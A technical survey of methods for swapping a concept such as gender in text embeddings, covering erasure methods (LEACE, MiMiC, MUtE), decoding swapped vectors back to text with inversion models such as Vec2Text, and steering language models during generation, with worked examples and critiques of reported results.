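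Lemberger and Saillenfest justify the regression with a causal graph. Let *Z* be the concept, *X*<sup>∥</sup> the remainder, *X*<sup>⊥</sup> the kept part and *Ŷ* the prediction of a classifier that reads the vector. The arrows are

$$Z \rightarrow X^{\parallel} \leftarrow X^{\perp}, \qquad X^{\parallel} \rightarrow \hat{Y} \leftarrow X^{\perp}$$

The concept and the kept part both influence the remainder. No arrow joins the concept to the kept part, so changing a text's gender would leave the kept part unchanged.

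They also assume the kept part has the same mean and covariance in every group. Because they treat each group as Gaussian, the remainder is a linear function of the kept part plus random noise. The linear function and the size of the noise can differ between groups.

The regression then follows from Pearl's three steps. Abduction recovers the kept part from the man's text, along with the noise that affected his remainder. The model has an independent noise variable for each gender, so his text gives no information about the noise that would have applied to a woman. Action sets the gender to female. Prediction computes the remainder with the women's linear function and adds the women's noise, which is unknown but averages zero. The counterfactual is therefore a distribution of vectors, and its expected value is the regression's prediction.

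For the text at (1, 2), this distribution stretches along the direction (3, 1), with its centre at (1.46, 2.15) and a standard deviation of 1.75. Mean matching moves the text to (4, 3), which is on the same line, about one and a half standard deviations from the centre.

The counterfactual's position depends on the choice to use a separate noise variable for each value. If the noise, measured in standard deviations, were instead the same under both values, a text whose remainder is 1.15 standard deviations above the source regression's prediction would have a counterfactual 1.15 standard deviations above the target regression's prediction, at (3.38, 2.79). Lemberger and Saillenfest reject this version because nothing about how texts arise can justify tying a text's position to its counterfactual's in this way. But independent noise is a strong assumption too. If a biography's topic or length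 also affects the remainder, rewriting the pronouns would not change that influence, so there would be no reason to resample it.

### How much of the concept the kept part still carries

If the causal model were right, the kept part would be independent of the concept, and no probe could predict the concept from it. That independence already fails in the two-group example. The variance of *b* is 37 in the source group and 13 in the target group, so a probe that responds to spread can partly separate the groups.

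It fails much more clearly on real texts. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks as probes before and after applying LEACE. Their results also apply to the kept part, because it contains the same information as LEACE's output.

| Data | Concept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, vectors from BERT | Gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
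| GloVe word vectors | Male or female association | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DIAL tweets | Dialect, as a proxy for race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

Differences in occupation cannot explain the figure for Bias in Bios, because they predict gender far less accurately. BERT, an older encoder from Google, evidently stores gender in many directions besides the one that separates the averages.

Saillenfest and Lemberger looked for a projection that would also hide gender from neural networks. With 250 of the 768 dimensions left, a probe still recognised gender 59.7% of the time, and a classifier's accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80.0% to 70.1%. So a regression-based swap gives a man's vector a female remainder, but a neural network may still be able to tell from the kept part that he is a man.

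### Erasures that discard nothing else

The erasure in the regression-based swap leaves too much of the concept in the kept part and discards the other information in the remainder. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) described an erasure with neither fault. They call an erasure perfect if the erased vector is statistically independent of the concept. They proved that a perfectly erased vector can contain at most the information that the original holds beyond the concept. It reaches this limit only if one can recover the original from the erased vector and the concept value.

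The erasure must give every group the same distribution, or the erased vector would still contain information about the concept. It also must not map two vectors from the same group to the same point, or we could not recover the original. The erasure must therefore consist of one map per group, each taking its group one-to-one onto a shared distribution.

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, showed that such an erasure already contains a swap. If *f*<sub>s</sub> is the source group's map and *f*<sub>t</sub> the target group's, one can run the first forward and the second backward:

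$$r(x) = f_t^{-1}\big(f_s(x)\big)$$

The result has exactly the target group's distribution and the same erased vector as the original. In the two-group example, each group's map could subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviations. This maps the text at (1, 2) to (1, 1). Running the target group's map backward then turns (1, 1) into (5, 2), which matches MiMiC's result.

A swap can also produce an erasure. If an invertible swap matches the target group's distribution, using it to move every text into that group erases the concept perfectly, because all the edited vectors then have the same distribution.

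But the two requirements do not determine which texts share an erased vector. Suppose a dataset contains only four equally likely vectors, for a male nurse, a male surgeon, a female nurse and a female surgeon. One perfect erasure merges the two nurses and merges the two surgeons. Another merges the male nurse with the female surgeon and the male surgeon with the female nurse. Both hide gender completely and preserve one bit of information, so no measure of erasure or retained information can distinguish them. But the second turns every nurse into a surgeon when it is used as a swap.

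### Giving both groups the same shape, one round at a time

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues work with finite sets of vectors. MUtE, short for "maximum utility-preserving erasure", extends the idea to continuous ones. For the shared distribution it uses a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. To get there, it adapts a procedure from 2011 called rotation-based iterative Gaussianisation:

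1. A classifier predicts each text's concept value from its vector.
2. The method rotates the vectors of all groups in the same way. The new axes are the principal axes of one group, along which that group's coordinates are uncorrelated. The groups take turns from round to round.
3. Within each group, it reshapes each coordinate to a normal distribution. It finds what fraction of the group's training texts have a lower value, then replaces the value with the point on the standard normal curve that has the same fraction below it.
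4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a probe can do no better on held-out data than always guessing the most common value.

For example, a value higher than 84% of its group becomes 1, because 84% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1. To swap the text, the method goes through the rounds in reverse order, using the target group's curves. If the target group's values in this coordinate are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the 1 becomes 5.

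One round is enough for the two-group example, whose coordinates are already normal and uncorrelated. In general, coordinates can each be normal and still depend on one another. For example, if the first coordinate is normal and the second equals either the first or its negative with equal chance, both are normal but the points form an X. After a rotation by 45 degrees, half of the points have a first coordinate of exactly zero, so that coordinate is no longer normal and the next reshaping can correct it. If the concept labels are right, no round can take a group further from the standard Gaussian. Saillenfest ran 70 rounds for Bias in Bios, 100 for GloVe and 150 for the tweets.

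This procedure tends to produce a pairing close to a shift between the group centres. In the first round, the reshaping sends each group's median to zero in every coordinate. Values from text encoders are usually fairly symmetric, so the median is close to the mean. A text at the centre of the source group therefore goes to zero and returns at the centre of the target group. If the groups have the same shape and differ only in position, the first round gives a text the same rank it would have after a shift by *d*. Later rounds then treat both groups identically, and the whole swap equals mean matching.

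Saillenfest wants a shift because language models have often been found to represent a concept as a direction, so a text and its counterfactual should differ by a roughly constant vector. This is an empirical regularity, and the algorithm only tends to produce a shift. When the groups differ in shape, later rounds bend the paths, and unlike MiMiC, the procedure doesn't keep the total movement small. To produce counterfactual texts, Saillenfest stopped after four rounds.

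The erasure works well against the probes. On Bias in Bios, a neural network recovered gender 53.2% of the time after MUtE, which is no better than guessing. But a method that preserves information can still change the layout of the space. In the GloVe data, only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours (the closest 1% of words) remained so after the erasure, compared with 13% and 10% for two earlier nonlinear methods.

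Applying all 70 rounds to the roughly 98,000 test biographies took 18.7 seconds. A neural network trained to imitate the erasure took 2.1 seconds, but it has no inverse, so it can't produce swaps.

### What happens to misclassified texts

MUtE's theory rests on two assumptions that conflict. For the reshaping to be invertible, a group's distribution must have no gaps, so Saillenfest assumes that every vector is possible in every group. The theory also assumes that a classifier can recover the concept from the vector without error. But if the same vector can come from a man's or a woman's biography, no classifier can always be right. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that no two groups share a vector. Saillenfest treats the perfect classifier as an idealisation, defensible because probes are often nearly perfect.

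In practice, MUtE learns each group's curves from the true labels but chooses which curves to apply from the predicted label. Consider a source text at (3, 0) in the two-group example. Its first coordinate is three standard deviations from the source mean but close to the target mean, so a good classifier assigns it to the target group. With the correct curves, the swap would move the text by (6, 1), to (9, 1). With the target group's curves, the method instead converts (3, 0) to (0, −1) and then moves it into the source group at (0, −2), a total shift of (−3, −2).

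Saillenfest saw the same effect in artificial two-dimensional data. A probe could identify the group 94% of the time in one version of the data and 81% in the other. After 20 rounds, probe accuracy fell to chance in both, but the misclassified points had moved roughly opposite to the correct direction.

These errors occur when the user asks to flip the concept. If the user instead asks for a particular value, such as female, and the classifier already classifies the text as being about a woman, the method runs the same map forward and backward, which leaves the text's representation unchanged. Supplying the true label solves both problems.

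How much this matters depends on the concept. A classifier that predicts gender with 99.4% accuracy would move about 590 of the 98,344 test biographies the wrong way. On the tweets, where accuracy is 88%, about one in eight would move the wrong way. MUtE still reduced a probe's accuracy on the tweets to 50.2%, so a successful erasure is no evidence that the swap moves each text the right way.

Saillenfest also derived a formula for how much misclassification sets back each round, and concluded that the setback is always positive. The derivation does not account for correctly and incorrectly classified texts landing on the same points. For two overlapping, normally distributed groups with equal spread and a cutoff halfway between them, the formula gives a negative setback and an impossible negative distance from the Gaussian. The misdirected points in the artificial data are better evidence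 of the damage than the formula.

### When the pairing is the right one

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) built the same link between erasure and swap into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The first half turns a vector into a code with the concept erased. The second half rebuilds the vector from that code and the concept value. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the code and the concept. To swap the concept, one gives the second half a different concept value.

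They also proved that such a swap gives the exact counterfactual under certain conditions. Suppose the concept and some unobserved content together determine each vector, different combinations always give different vectors, and the content is independent of the concept. Suppose also that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly and its code is independent of the concept. The swap could then be wrong in only one way, by pairing a text with a counterpart whose content is different but equally common. They rule this out by assuming that no rearrangement of the contents leaves the contents' distribution unchanged.

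In the example with four vectors, this assumption fails because nurses and surgeons are equally common. If 70% of each gender were nurses, it would hold, and the only one-to-one pairing that preserved the frequencies would match nurses with nurses. Simai and colleagues call the assumption mild, and it is for a short list of contents with distinct frequencies. But it is false for any continuous distribution. A standard Gaussian, for example, is unchanged by any rotation. Actual texts are discrete and might all have different probabilities, but no dataset is large enough to measure such small differences. For real representations, the choice of pairing therefore still depends on something outside the proof, such as MUtE's preference for a shift.

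Making content independent of the concept also causes a problem for biographies, because occupation is correlated with gender. Suppose 40% of the men in a dataset are nurses and 60% are surgeons, while 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons. A swap that gives the men exactly the women's distribution must turn at least two thirds of the male surgeons into female nurses. A more accurate classifier or more rounds of Gaussianisation would only enforce this more strictly, because a perfect erasure of gender must also remove any information about gender that occupation carries.

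Simai and colleagues studied this dependence in a simulation with three content coordinates and a concept with four values, varying how strongly the first coordinate determined the concept. Their erasure hid the concept at every setting and kept the other two coordinates almost intact, but it lost more of the first coordinate as the dependence grew. A classifier also assigned the swapped vectors the target value at every setting, even when the first coordinate fully determined the concept, so that the training data contained no example of the same content with a different concept value.

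MUtE requires a concept with separate values, such as male and female. A continuous property such as age has no groups to map onto a shared distribution. The method also handles only one concept at a time, so it does not extend directly to erasing gender and race together.

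## Turning a swapped representation back into text

Every map described so far outputs a vector. We can't tell from its 768 numbers whether a swap changed only the pronouns or the career as well, so we have to turn the vector back into text.

To turn a swapped vector back into a single word, it is enough to look up the nearest word. Lemberger and Saillenfest did this with a vocabulary of 150,000 GloVe words. The search turned "bridesmaids" into "groomsmen", "priests" into "priestesses" and "cufflinks" into "earrings", but also "maids" into "laborers" and "shirley" into "smith". It skipped any word closer to the original word than to the swapped vector, so it could never return the original, and even a swap that barely moved the vector would have produced a new word.

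A lookup also works only if the right answer is among the candidates. That is a fair assumption for words, but no collection contains a biography that describes Barry Wax as a woman. Whole texts therefore require an inversion model, which generates text from the representation.

### Guess, re-encode, correct

The decoded biographies in this section come from *Vec2Text*, an inversion method that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They were studying privacy, since many companies store vectors of documents with outside providers and assume that nobody can read them. Given a vector *e*, the aim is to find the text whose own encoding points most nearly in the same direction:

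$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos\big(\mathrm{enc}(x),\, e\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and lower the further apart they point. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained two language models, one to guess and one to correct:

1. The first model reads the target vector and writes a guess.
2. The encoder turns the guess into a vector.
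3. The second model writes a better text. As *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of the work, sets out, its inputs are the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the vectors stop getting closer or the allotted rounds run out.

In one example, the original sentence described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but described him as an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen (cosine 0.85). The second guess had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town (0.99). The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly.

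By the second attempt the cosine was already 0.99, but the birthday and birthplace were still wrong. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.99 means a distance of about 0.14. Details such as dates and towns therefore depend on very small differences between vectors, which an edit can easily disturb.

A corrector that received the re-encoded guess recovered 52.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly after 50 rounds, while one without this feedback recovered 4.2%. Keeping several candidates in each round, chosen by how close their vectors were to the target, raised exact recovery from 52.0% to 92%. The starting guess hardly matters, since the method did almost as well after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens.

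The method recovers short passages more often than long ones. With an OpenAI encoder, it recovered 60.9% of passages that averaged 32 tokens but 8.0% of passages that averaged 81. The median biography in Bias in Bios has 72 tokens.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether noise would prevent the vectors from being decoded. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, which displaces a 768-dimensional vector by about 0.28. The decoded text's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many runs of one to four words it shares with the original, fell to 13% of its previous value. Document search with the same noisy vectors became only 2% worse, so a displacement that hardly affects search can make decoding much less accurate.

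A swap also displaces the vector, but it should do less damage than random noise because it moves the vector towards the encodings of real texts. Still, there may be no text that encodes to exactly the swapped vector. One can check the decoded text by encoding it again. If the resulting vector is far from the swapped one, the text is poor evidence about what the swap did.

### Decoding a swapped biography

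Avitan and colleagues put an edit between the encoder and the inversion model. If *r* is the edit, the new text is

$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(r(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big)$$

where enc<sup>−1</sup> stands for the inversion model, which only approximates a true inverse. The encoder was GTR-base, a Google model for text retrieval that produces vectors with 768 dimensions. Since biographies are longer than 32 tokens, they trained an inversion model on 64-token passages from Wikipedia and then on Bias in Bios. They analysed biographies of up to 64 tokens, 7,578 of men and 6,982 of women.

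The inversion model changes the text even without an edit. The inversion of one unedited biography included a degree from the "Architectural Association School of Design and Design", and another mentioned "best practices" three times in one sentence. Comparing an edited output with the unedited inversion, rather than with the original text, therefore gives a better measure of what the edit changed.

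The measured effect of editing on fluency depends heavily on which texts serve as the baseline. Avitan and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 18 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. Measured with Mistral 7B, the original biographies scored 22.62 and the unedited inversions 18.17. MiMiC scored 18.29, LEACE 18.82 and MiMiC+, the stronger version of the swap, 19.14. The edits themselves therefore reduced fluency very little. The edited texts had lower perplexity than the originals because the inversion model, not the edits, had replaced unusual wording with more predictable wording.

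Perplexity is a weak test. Among the decoded texts, those from MiMiC+ scored best under GPT-2, an older model, and worst under Mistral. Repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict, and so can a fluent sentence about the wrong branch of law.

### What readers noticed

Most annotations of the swapped texts matched the target gender. Pushing the vectors further with MiMiC+ raised the share only slightly, from 82% to 84% for women's biographies and from 86% to 88% for men's.

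The annotators also compared each edited text with the original biography. The table shows how many judgements out of 100 favoured the original, favoured the edited text, or rated the two the same.

| Edit | Readability: original / edited / same | Grammar: original / edited / same |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 71 / 21 / 8 | 37 / 6 / 57 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 41 / 44 / 15 | 30 / 18 / 52 |
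| MiMiC+, female to male | 76 / 14 / 10 | 38 / 13 / 49 |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 41 / 46 / 13 | 34 / 21 / 45 |
| LEACE, women's biographies | 55 / 16 / 29 | 36 / 16 / 48 |
| LEACE, men's biographies | 52 / 28 / 20 | 29 / 13 / 58 |

Avitan and colleagues conclude that only the swaps from female to male made the texts significantly worse, and only in readability. But they tested whether the original won more than half of all judgements, so every "same" counted against the original. When annotators did prefer one text's grammar after the female-to-male MiMiC swap, they chose the original 37 times and the altered text 6 times. The original also won nine of the other eleven comparisons in the table. The two exceptions were both for readability after a swap from male to female. Agreement between annotators was only fair, so the smaller differences may be noise.

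The annotators did not see the unedited inversions, so these losses include damage from the inversion model. That damage probably doesn't explain why swaps from female to male read worse. If women's biographies were much harder to invert, LEACE should show a similar imbalance, but with LEACE, annotators preferred the original about equally often for women (55) and men (52).

The texts decoded after LEACE were rarely neutral, but annotators read almost the same share as male for women's biographies (66%) as for men's (64%). This suggests that the edited vector gave the inversion model almost no information about the original gender. The model usually defaulted to male, although men make up only 52% of the dataset.

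Other neural networks can still recognise gender after LEACE, but they learned from the edited vectors. The inversion model learned from unedited vectors, in which gender is easy to read linearly, so it probably never had to learn the subtler traces that LEACE leaves behind. The other networks also read vectors from a different encoder, BERT. A decoded text can therefore show what one inversion model extracts from a vector, but not everything the vector contains.

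### What changed besides the gender

To find the side effects, Avitan and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the edited and unedited inversions, and ranked the words by

$$\log\frac{p(w \mid \text{edited and inverted})}{p(w \mid \text{inverted only})}$$

This accounts for changes that the inversion model makes by itself. The ranking favours rare words, since a word that drops from six occurrences to none scores highly, and the lists include several meaningless ten-digit numbers. Most of the other words follow a clear pattern.

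When MiMiC turned men's biographies into women's, "ms", "she's" and "marie" became more common, but so did "newborn", "domestic", "geriatric" and "maternal". "Enterprise", "prof", "hardware" and "trustee" became rarer. In the other direction, "developer", "managers" and "llp" (a form of partnership common among law firms) became more common, while "caring", "classrooms", "refugee" and "lingerie" became rarer.

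LEACE moved each group's vocabulary partway towards the other's. Women's biographies gained "mr", "authority" and "adventure" and lost "compassion" and "babies". Men's biographies gained "ms", "colleagues" and "teach" and lost "elite" and "mentor". This fits the geometry, since LEACE moves both groups to a common average between them.

Avitan and colleagues also report that swaps from male to female often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". One paediatrician kept the title, but the certificate from the American Board of Pediatrics in the unedited inversion became one from an academy of nurse practitioners in the swapped text. A business professor's research interests changed from data mining and information security to e-health and patient satisfaction.

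In one biography, the unedited inversion described Naomi, a nurse with a master's degree in nursing. After a swap from female to male, the text still described a nurse named Naomi and called her "she", but her master's degree was now in cardiology. The edit was too weak to change the pronouns but strong enough to change the degree, so no single strength setting would have fixed both errors.

MiMiC+ makes both kinds of change stronger. It applies MiMiC and then adds twice the difference between the group means, so the average man's vector moves three times as far as under MiMiC and ends up well beyond the average woman's. The printed formula subtracts the means in the wrong order, which would push the vectors back towards the men's. MiMiC evidently left more of the most common male pronouns in place than MiMiC+ did. "He", "his" and "him" were not among the thirty words that declined most in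 men's biographies after MiMiC, but they were near the top of the list after MiMiC+.

The text also became more stereotyped. "Nurses", "parenting", "mothers" and "maternity" were now among the words that became more common, and "engineer" and "developer" were among those that became rarer. A doctor in Arkansas with the credentials "MD" became a registered nurse. A Dr. Meka became "Ms. Meka", although her PhD stayed in the text. Whether such changes are errors depends on what the counterfactual is meant to change, but moving the vector this far is unsuitable when only the gender should change.

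### More pronouns changed, less text preserved

Saillenfest measured both sides of this trade-off on 628 test biographies of under 32 tokens. Saillenfest used a set of rules to rewrite each biography with the other gender, which gave a true counterfactual for comparison. Saillenfest then used several maps, supplied with the true gender labels, to swap the gender in the original biographies' GTR vectors, and decoded the results with a Vec2Text model.

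To measure the change of gender, Saillenfest counted words such as "he", "her", "Mr" and "herself" in the decoded texts and calculated the share that matched the target gender. BLEU measures how much of the wording matches the true counterfactual. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model gives the words in context, so different words with similar meanings can also score well. The top row shows what the inversion model produced from the vectors of the true counterfactuals.

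| Vector passed to the inversion model | Share of gender words that match the target | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual | 0.98 | 78.7 | 0.98 |
| Mean matching | 0.46 | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| MiMiC | 0.65 | 60.5 | 0.97 |
| MUtE | 0.85 | 32.9 | 0.93 |
| Linear version of MUtE | 0.92 | 31.2 | 0.93 |

Mean matching left more than half of the gender words unchanged. MUtE changed far more of them but kept much less of the original wording. Saillenfest argues that the first two maps have high overlap largely because they barely edit the vector, so the inversion model reproduces the original text. On this view, changing gender thoroughly requires deep changes to the text, which lower a method's BLEU score.

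The top row of the table contradicts this. When the inversion model received the right vectors, 98% of the gender words matched the target and BLEU was 78.7. A text's gender can therefore change completely while most of its wording stays the same. The inversion model lowers BLEU from 100 to 78.7, and MUtE's vectors lower it by a further 46 points.

Leaving the pronouns alone lowers BLEU in this test, because the reference text has the new pronouns. The biography that begins "He received his BA" and later mentions "his PhD" has 24 words, which make 21 runs of four. An exact copy of the original would get three pronouns wrong and so spoil seven of those runs. Mean matching and MiMiC lose points in this way and still score almost twice as high as MUtE, so they must preserve the rest of the text much better. MUtE's loss of overlap is therefore a real drawback, although Saillenfest is right that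 overlap alone can't show whether a swap worked, since copying the original would also score well.

The decoded texts illustrate that drawback. In one example, the original text describes a man with a BA from Mercyhurst College in Erie, Pennsylvania (misspelled "Eric" in the data), and a PhD from the University of South Carolina. MUtE made every pronoun female, but it also placed Mercyhurst College in South Carolina and changed the source of the PhD to "Eric University in Pennsylvania". MiMiC kept both institutions but added a stray "Tri Carolina" and began with "He received her BA".

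Saillenfest cites MUtE's high BERTScore as a sign that it preserved the meaning, but a high score is not enough to show this. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested inversion models on short texts and obtained BERTScores above 0.87 for every kind of prose, even where only about one text in nine was recovered exactly. They warn that the score does not measure whether names and numbers are preserved, and these make up much of a biography.

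To make a linear version of MUtE, Saillenfest fitted one linear regression for each direction of the swap, predicting MUtE's output from its input. The resulting map changed more gender words than MUtE, with almost the same BLEU. Since this map and MiMiC are both affine, nonlinearity doesn't explain why MUtE changes more pronouns than MiMiC. The difference comes from where the maps send the vectors. MUtE isn't designed to keep the total movement small, and it may disturb many directions unrelated to gender.

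The comparison doesn't include a stronger version of the simple maps. Mean matching at twice the normal strength, or MiMiC+, might change as many pronouns as MUtE while preserving more of the text. It might also produce more stereotypes, as it did for Avitan and colleagues. Without that test, the table shows that MUtE edits more than MiMiC at their standard settings, but it doesn't show whether MUtE strikes a better balance between changing pronouns and preserving the text.

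### Why MiMiC scores differently in the two studies

With MiMiC, 82–86% of annotations matched the target gender in one study, but only 65% of gender words did in Saillenfest's, partly because the two studies counted different things. If the target is female, a text with "He received her BA" and "her PhD" scores two thirds on Saillenfest's measure, because two of its three gender words are female. An annotator gives one answer for the whole text, which may well be "female". Annotators can also rely on first names, which Saillenfest's word list leaves out.

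The inversion models differ too. Avitan and colleagues trained theirs on biographies, which nearly always use the same pronoun throughout. Given a vector between male and female, such a model will probably use one gender consistently. Saillenfest mentions no training on biographies, and a more general model may be more likely to mix pronouns. If so, mixed pronouns show that the swap moved the vector only part of the way.

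Text length could also matter. Saillenfest's texts had fewer than 32 tokens, while Avitan and colleagues' had up to 64. GTR-base averages over a text's tokens, so each pronoun contributes more to the vector when the text is short. A shift fitted to biographies of all lengths may therefore be too small for the shortest ones.

Nobody has applied both measures to the same decoded texts, so we don't know how much each difference contributes. But Saillenfest's inversion model wrote the right pronouns 98% of the time when given the vector of a true counterfactual. The drop to 65% must therefore come mainly from MiMiC's vectors, and some incomplete swaps probably don't show up in the annotators' higher figures.

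### Newer inversion models

Better decoding would make it easier to see what a swap did. Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for two commercial encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral, and for GTR-base. They needed only the encoders' outputs, so the approach could also be used to decode swaps on vectors from a paid service. On five graphics cards, training took about 32 hours for GTR-base and 61 hours for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

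Elaasar and Lopes tested the models on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For general instructions, such as a user might give a chatbot, the models recovered 24.5% of the texts exactly from OpenAI's vectors and 11.1% from GTR-base's. For instructions about health, the figures were 47.4% and 14.8%. These rates are well below the 92% that Morris and colleagues reached, but the conditions were harder, with only five rounds of correction, a single candidate, and test texts from different sources than the training data. Someone decoding swaps should allow more rounds and several candidates, and should train on texts like those to be edited.

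*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes ZSinvert, a method that turns embeddings back into text without training for the particular encoder. Its output shares about half of its words with the original, whether the text has 16 tokens or 128. That is enough to reveal the topic of a biography but not to check whether a swap left the details unchanged.

A larger language model helps with longer texts. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical trial abstracts, which average 304 tokens. A small adapter network converts an abstract's vector into the kind of input that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, normally receives for a word. The researchers trained the adapter and part of the language model to write the abstract from this input without a correction loop.

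ctELM's output is far more fluent than that of a Vec2Text model trained on the same abstracts. An automatic judge scored ctELM's fluency at 0.92 out of 1 and Vec2Text's at 0.29. Two medically trained experts also tried to tell real abstracts from decoded ones. They mistook ctELM's abstract for the real one in 44% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and Vec2Text's in 2%.

Fidelity improved much less. When the judge rated whether the text described the same trial, ctELM scored 0.34 and Vec2Text scored 0.26. ctELM changed 463 patients to 1,000 and replaced drugs with related ones. These errors are harder to notice than Vec2Text's because ctELM's abstracts are well written, whereas phrases like "a single dose of a single dose" make it clear to readers that Vec2Text's output is unreliable.

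Ondov and colleagues also shifted the vectors along a direction for the participants' sex. To find this direction, they took 50 abstracts of single-sex trials, had a language model reverse the sex in each, and trained a linear classifier on all 100 abstracts. They shifted each vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, then rescaled it to length 1 to match the encoder's own vectors. When they applied the shift at full strength, the decoded trials had participants of the other sex.

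Each real abstract was paired with a counterpart that differed only in the participants' sex, so the two groups covered the same diseases and treatments. In Bias in Bios, the groups also differ in occupation, so a map fitted to them can turn a doctor into a nurse. Fitting the map to even a modest number of rewritten biographies might reduce such errors, though Ondov and colleagues did not test whether their pairs had that effect.

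At lower strengths, some decoded abstracts were neutral, meaning that they included both sexes or mentioned neither. Others were about only men or only women. Sex is easier to leave out of a trial report than an English biography, so the lack of neutral biographies after LEACE may be due to the type of text as much as the edit.

The shift hardly affected how plausible the abstracts seemed. In an automatic version of the experts' test, a language model classified as real 39% of the abstracts decoded from unedited vectors and 38% of those decoded after a half-strength shift. Encoding the abstracts again gave vectors fairly close to the shifted ones at low strengths, but the match became worse once the shift was strong enough to change the sex in every abstract.

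## Swapping a concept while a model writes

An inversion model turns one edited vector into a whole text, whereas a language model writes one token at a time and computes new vectors for each. At every step, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. The model uses the last layer's vector to score each token in the vocabulary, then draws the next token according to these scores. One can swap the concept in the vectors at one or more layers, at every step. The layers after the edit then turn the edited vectors into words, so no inversion model is needed.

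The result is usually fluent, but the edit happens many times instead of once. Every token it changes also becomes part of the input for later tokens. If a swap turns "He" into "She", the model will probably continue with "her" without further editing. If it turns "law" into "nursing", the rest of the biography will be about nursing. It is also harder to tell what the swap should have preserved, because there is no original text to compare the output with, only a prompt.

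### Making GPT-2 less toxic

In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested mean matching and MiMiC on GPT-2 large as it generated text. They fitted both maps to online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. At each step, they edited the model's last-layer vector if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They gave the model 10,000 non-toxic prompts, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and used an automatic classifier to score them for toxicity.

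The probability of toxic output fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with mean matching and to 0.09 with MiMiC. The text also became less predictable: its perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with MiMiC. MiMiC did about as well as training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, which gave a probability of 0.09 and a perplexity of 30.3. The best method in the comparison, DExperts, reached 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2, but unlike the affine maps, it requires additional training.

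This edit comes after the last layer, so the only step left is to score the next token. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant, so adding *d* to the vector raises or lowers each token's score by an amount fixed for that token. Mean matching at this layer therefore makes the same adjustments to the scores whenever the vector is on the toxic side. An edit at a lower layer can have different effects in different contexts because the layers above it are nonlinear.

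Singh and colleagues fitted the maps to the vector of each comment's last token, since only that vector reflects the whole comment. But they applied the maps at every step, mostly in the middle of a sentence. They suggest that this mismatch is one reason the maps did worse than the best methods.

In the earlier two-group example, the source mean was (0, 0), the target mean was (3, 1), and MiMiC multiplied the coordinates by 2 and ½. Suppose these figures describe the ends of sentences, and that vectors in the middle of a sentence are shifted by (2, 2) in both groups. The average mid-sentence vector is then (2, 2) in the source group and (5, 3) in the target group. Mean matching would correctly move (2, 2) to (5, 3), because the shift is the same in both groups. MiMiC would rescale the shift as well and wrongly move the vector to (7, 2). However, the rule would stop either map from moving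 the vector, because (2, 2) is closer to the target mean than to the source mean and would be treated as already harmless.

Despite the mismatch, MiMiC reduced toxicity more than mean matching did. Fitting the maps to vectors from all positions in a text could avoid the mismatch.

### Turning horses into motorcycles

*MidSteer* reports more recent experiments on chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, comparing the MidSteer map with LEACE-Switch and with a plain reflection across the hyperplane that passes through the origin at right angles to the difference in means. The methods edit the output of every self-attention layer, the part of the model that passes information between tokens.

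The concept pairs were horse to motorcycle, dog to cat, and chihuahua to muffin. The researchers filled about 80 templates, such as "How to clean a {}?", with the source concept, the target concept and four others, and generated ten answers to each question. A language model then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer related to a given concept. After a good swap, the model gives answers about motorcycles when asked about horses, and its answers to questions about motorcycles, cows and legislators don't change.

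The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. The first two columns of scores give the horse score followed by the motorcycle score. The ratings come from GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to check their main judge, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini distinguishes similar concepts better. At the weakest setting, it gave texts about wolves a dog score of 3.1, while Llama 3.1 8B gave them 7.8.

| Edit and strength | Questions about horses | Questions about motorcycles | Cow score, questions about cows |
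|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Plain reflection, 2 | 2.2 / 7.6 | 0.9 / 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Plain reflection, 4 | 1.7 / 7.0 | 5.2 / 3.1 | 8.3 |
| LEACE-Switch, 1 | 9.7 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 9.7 | 9.8 |
| LEACE-Switch, 2 | 3.9 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 6.3 | 9.8 |
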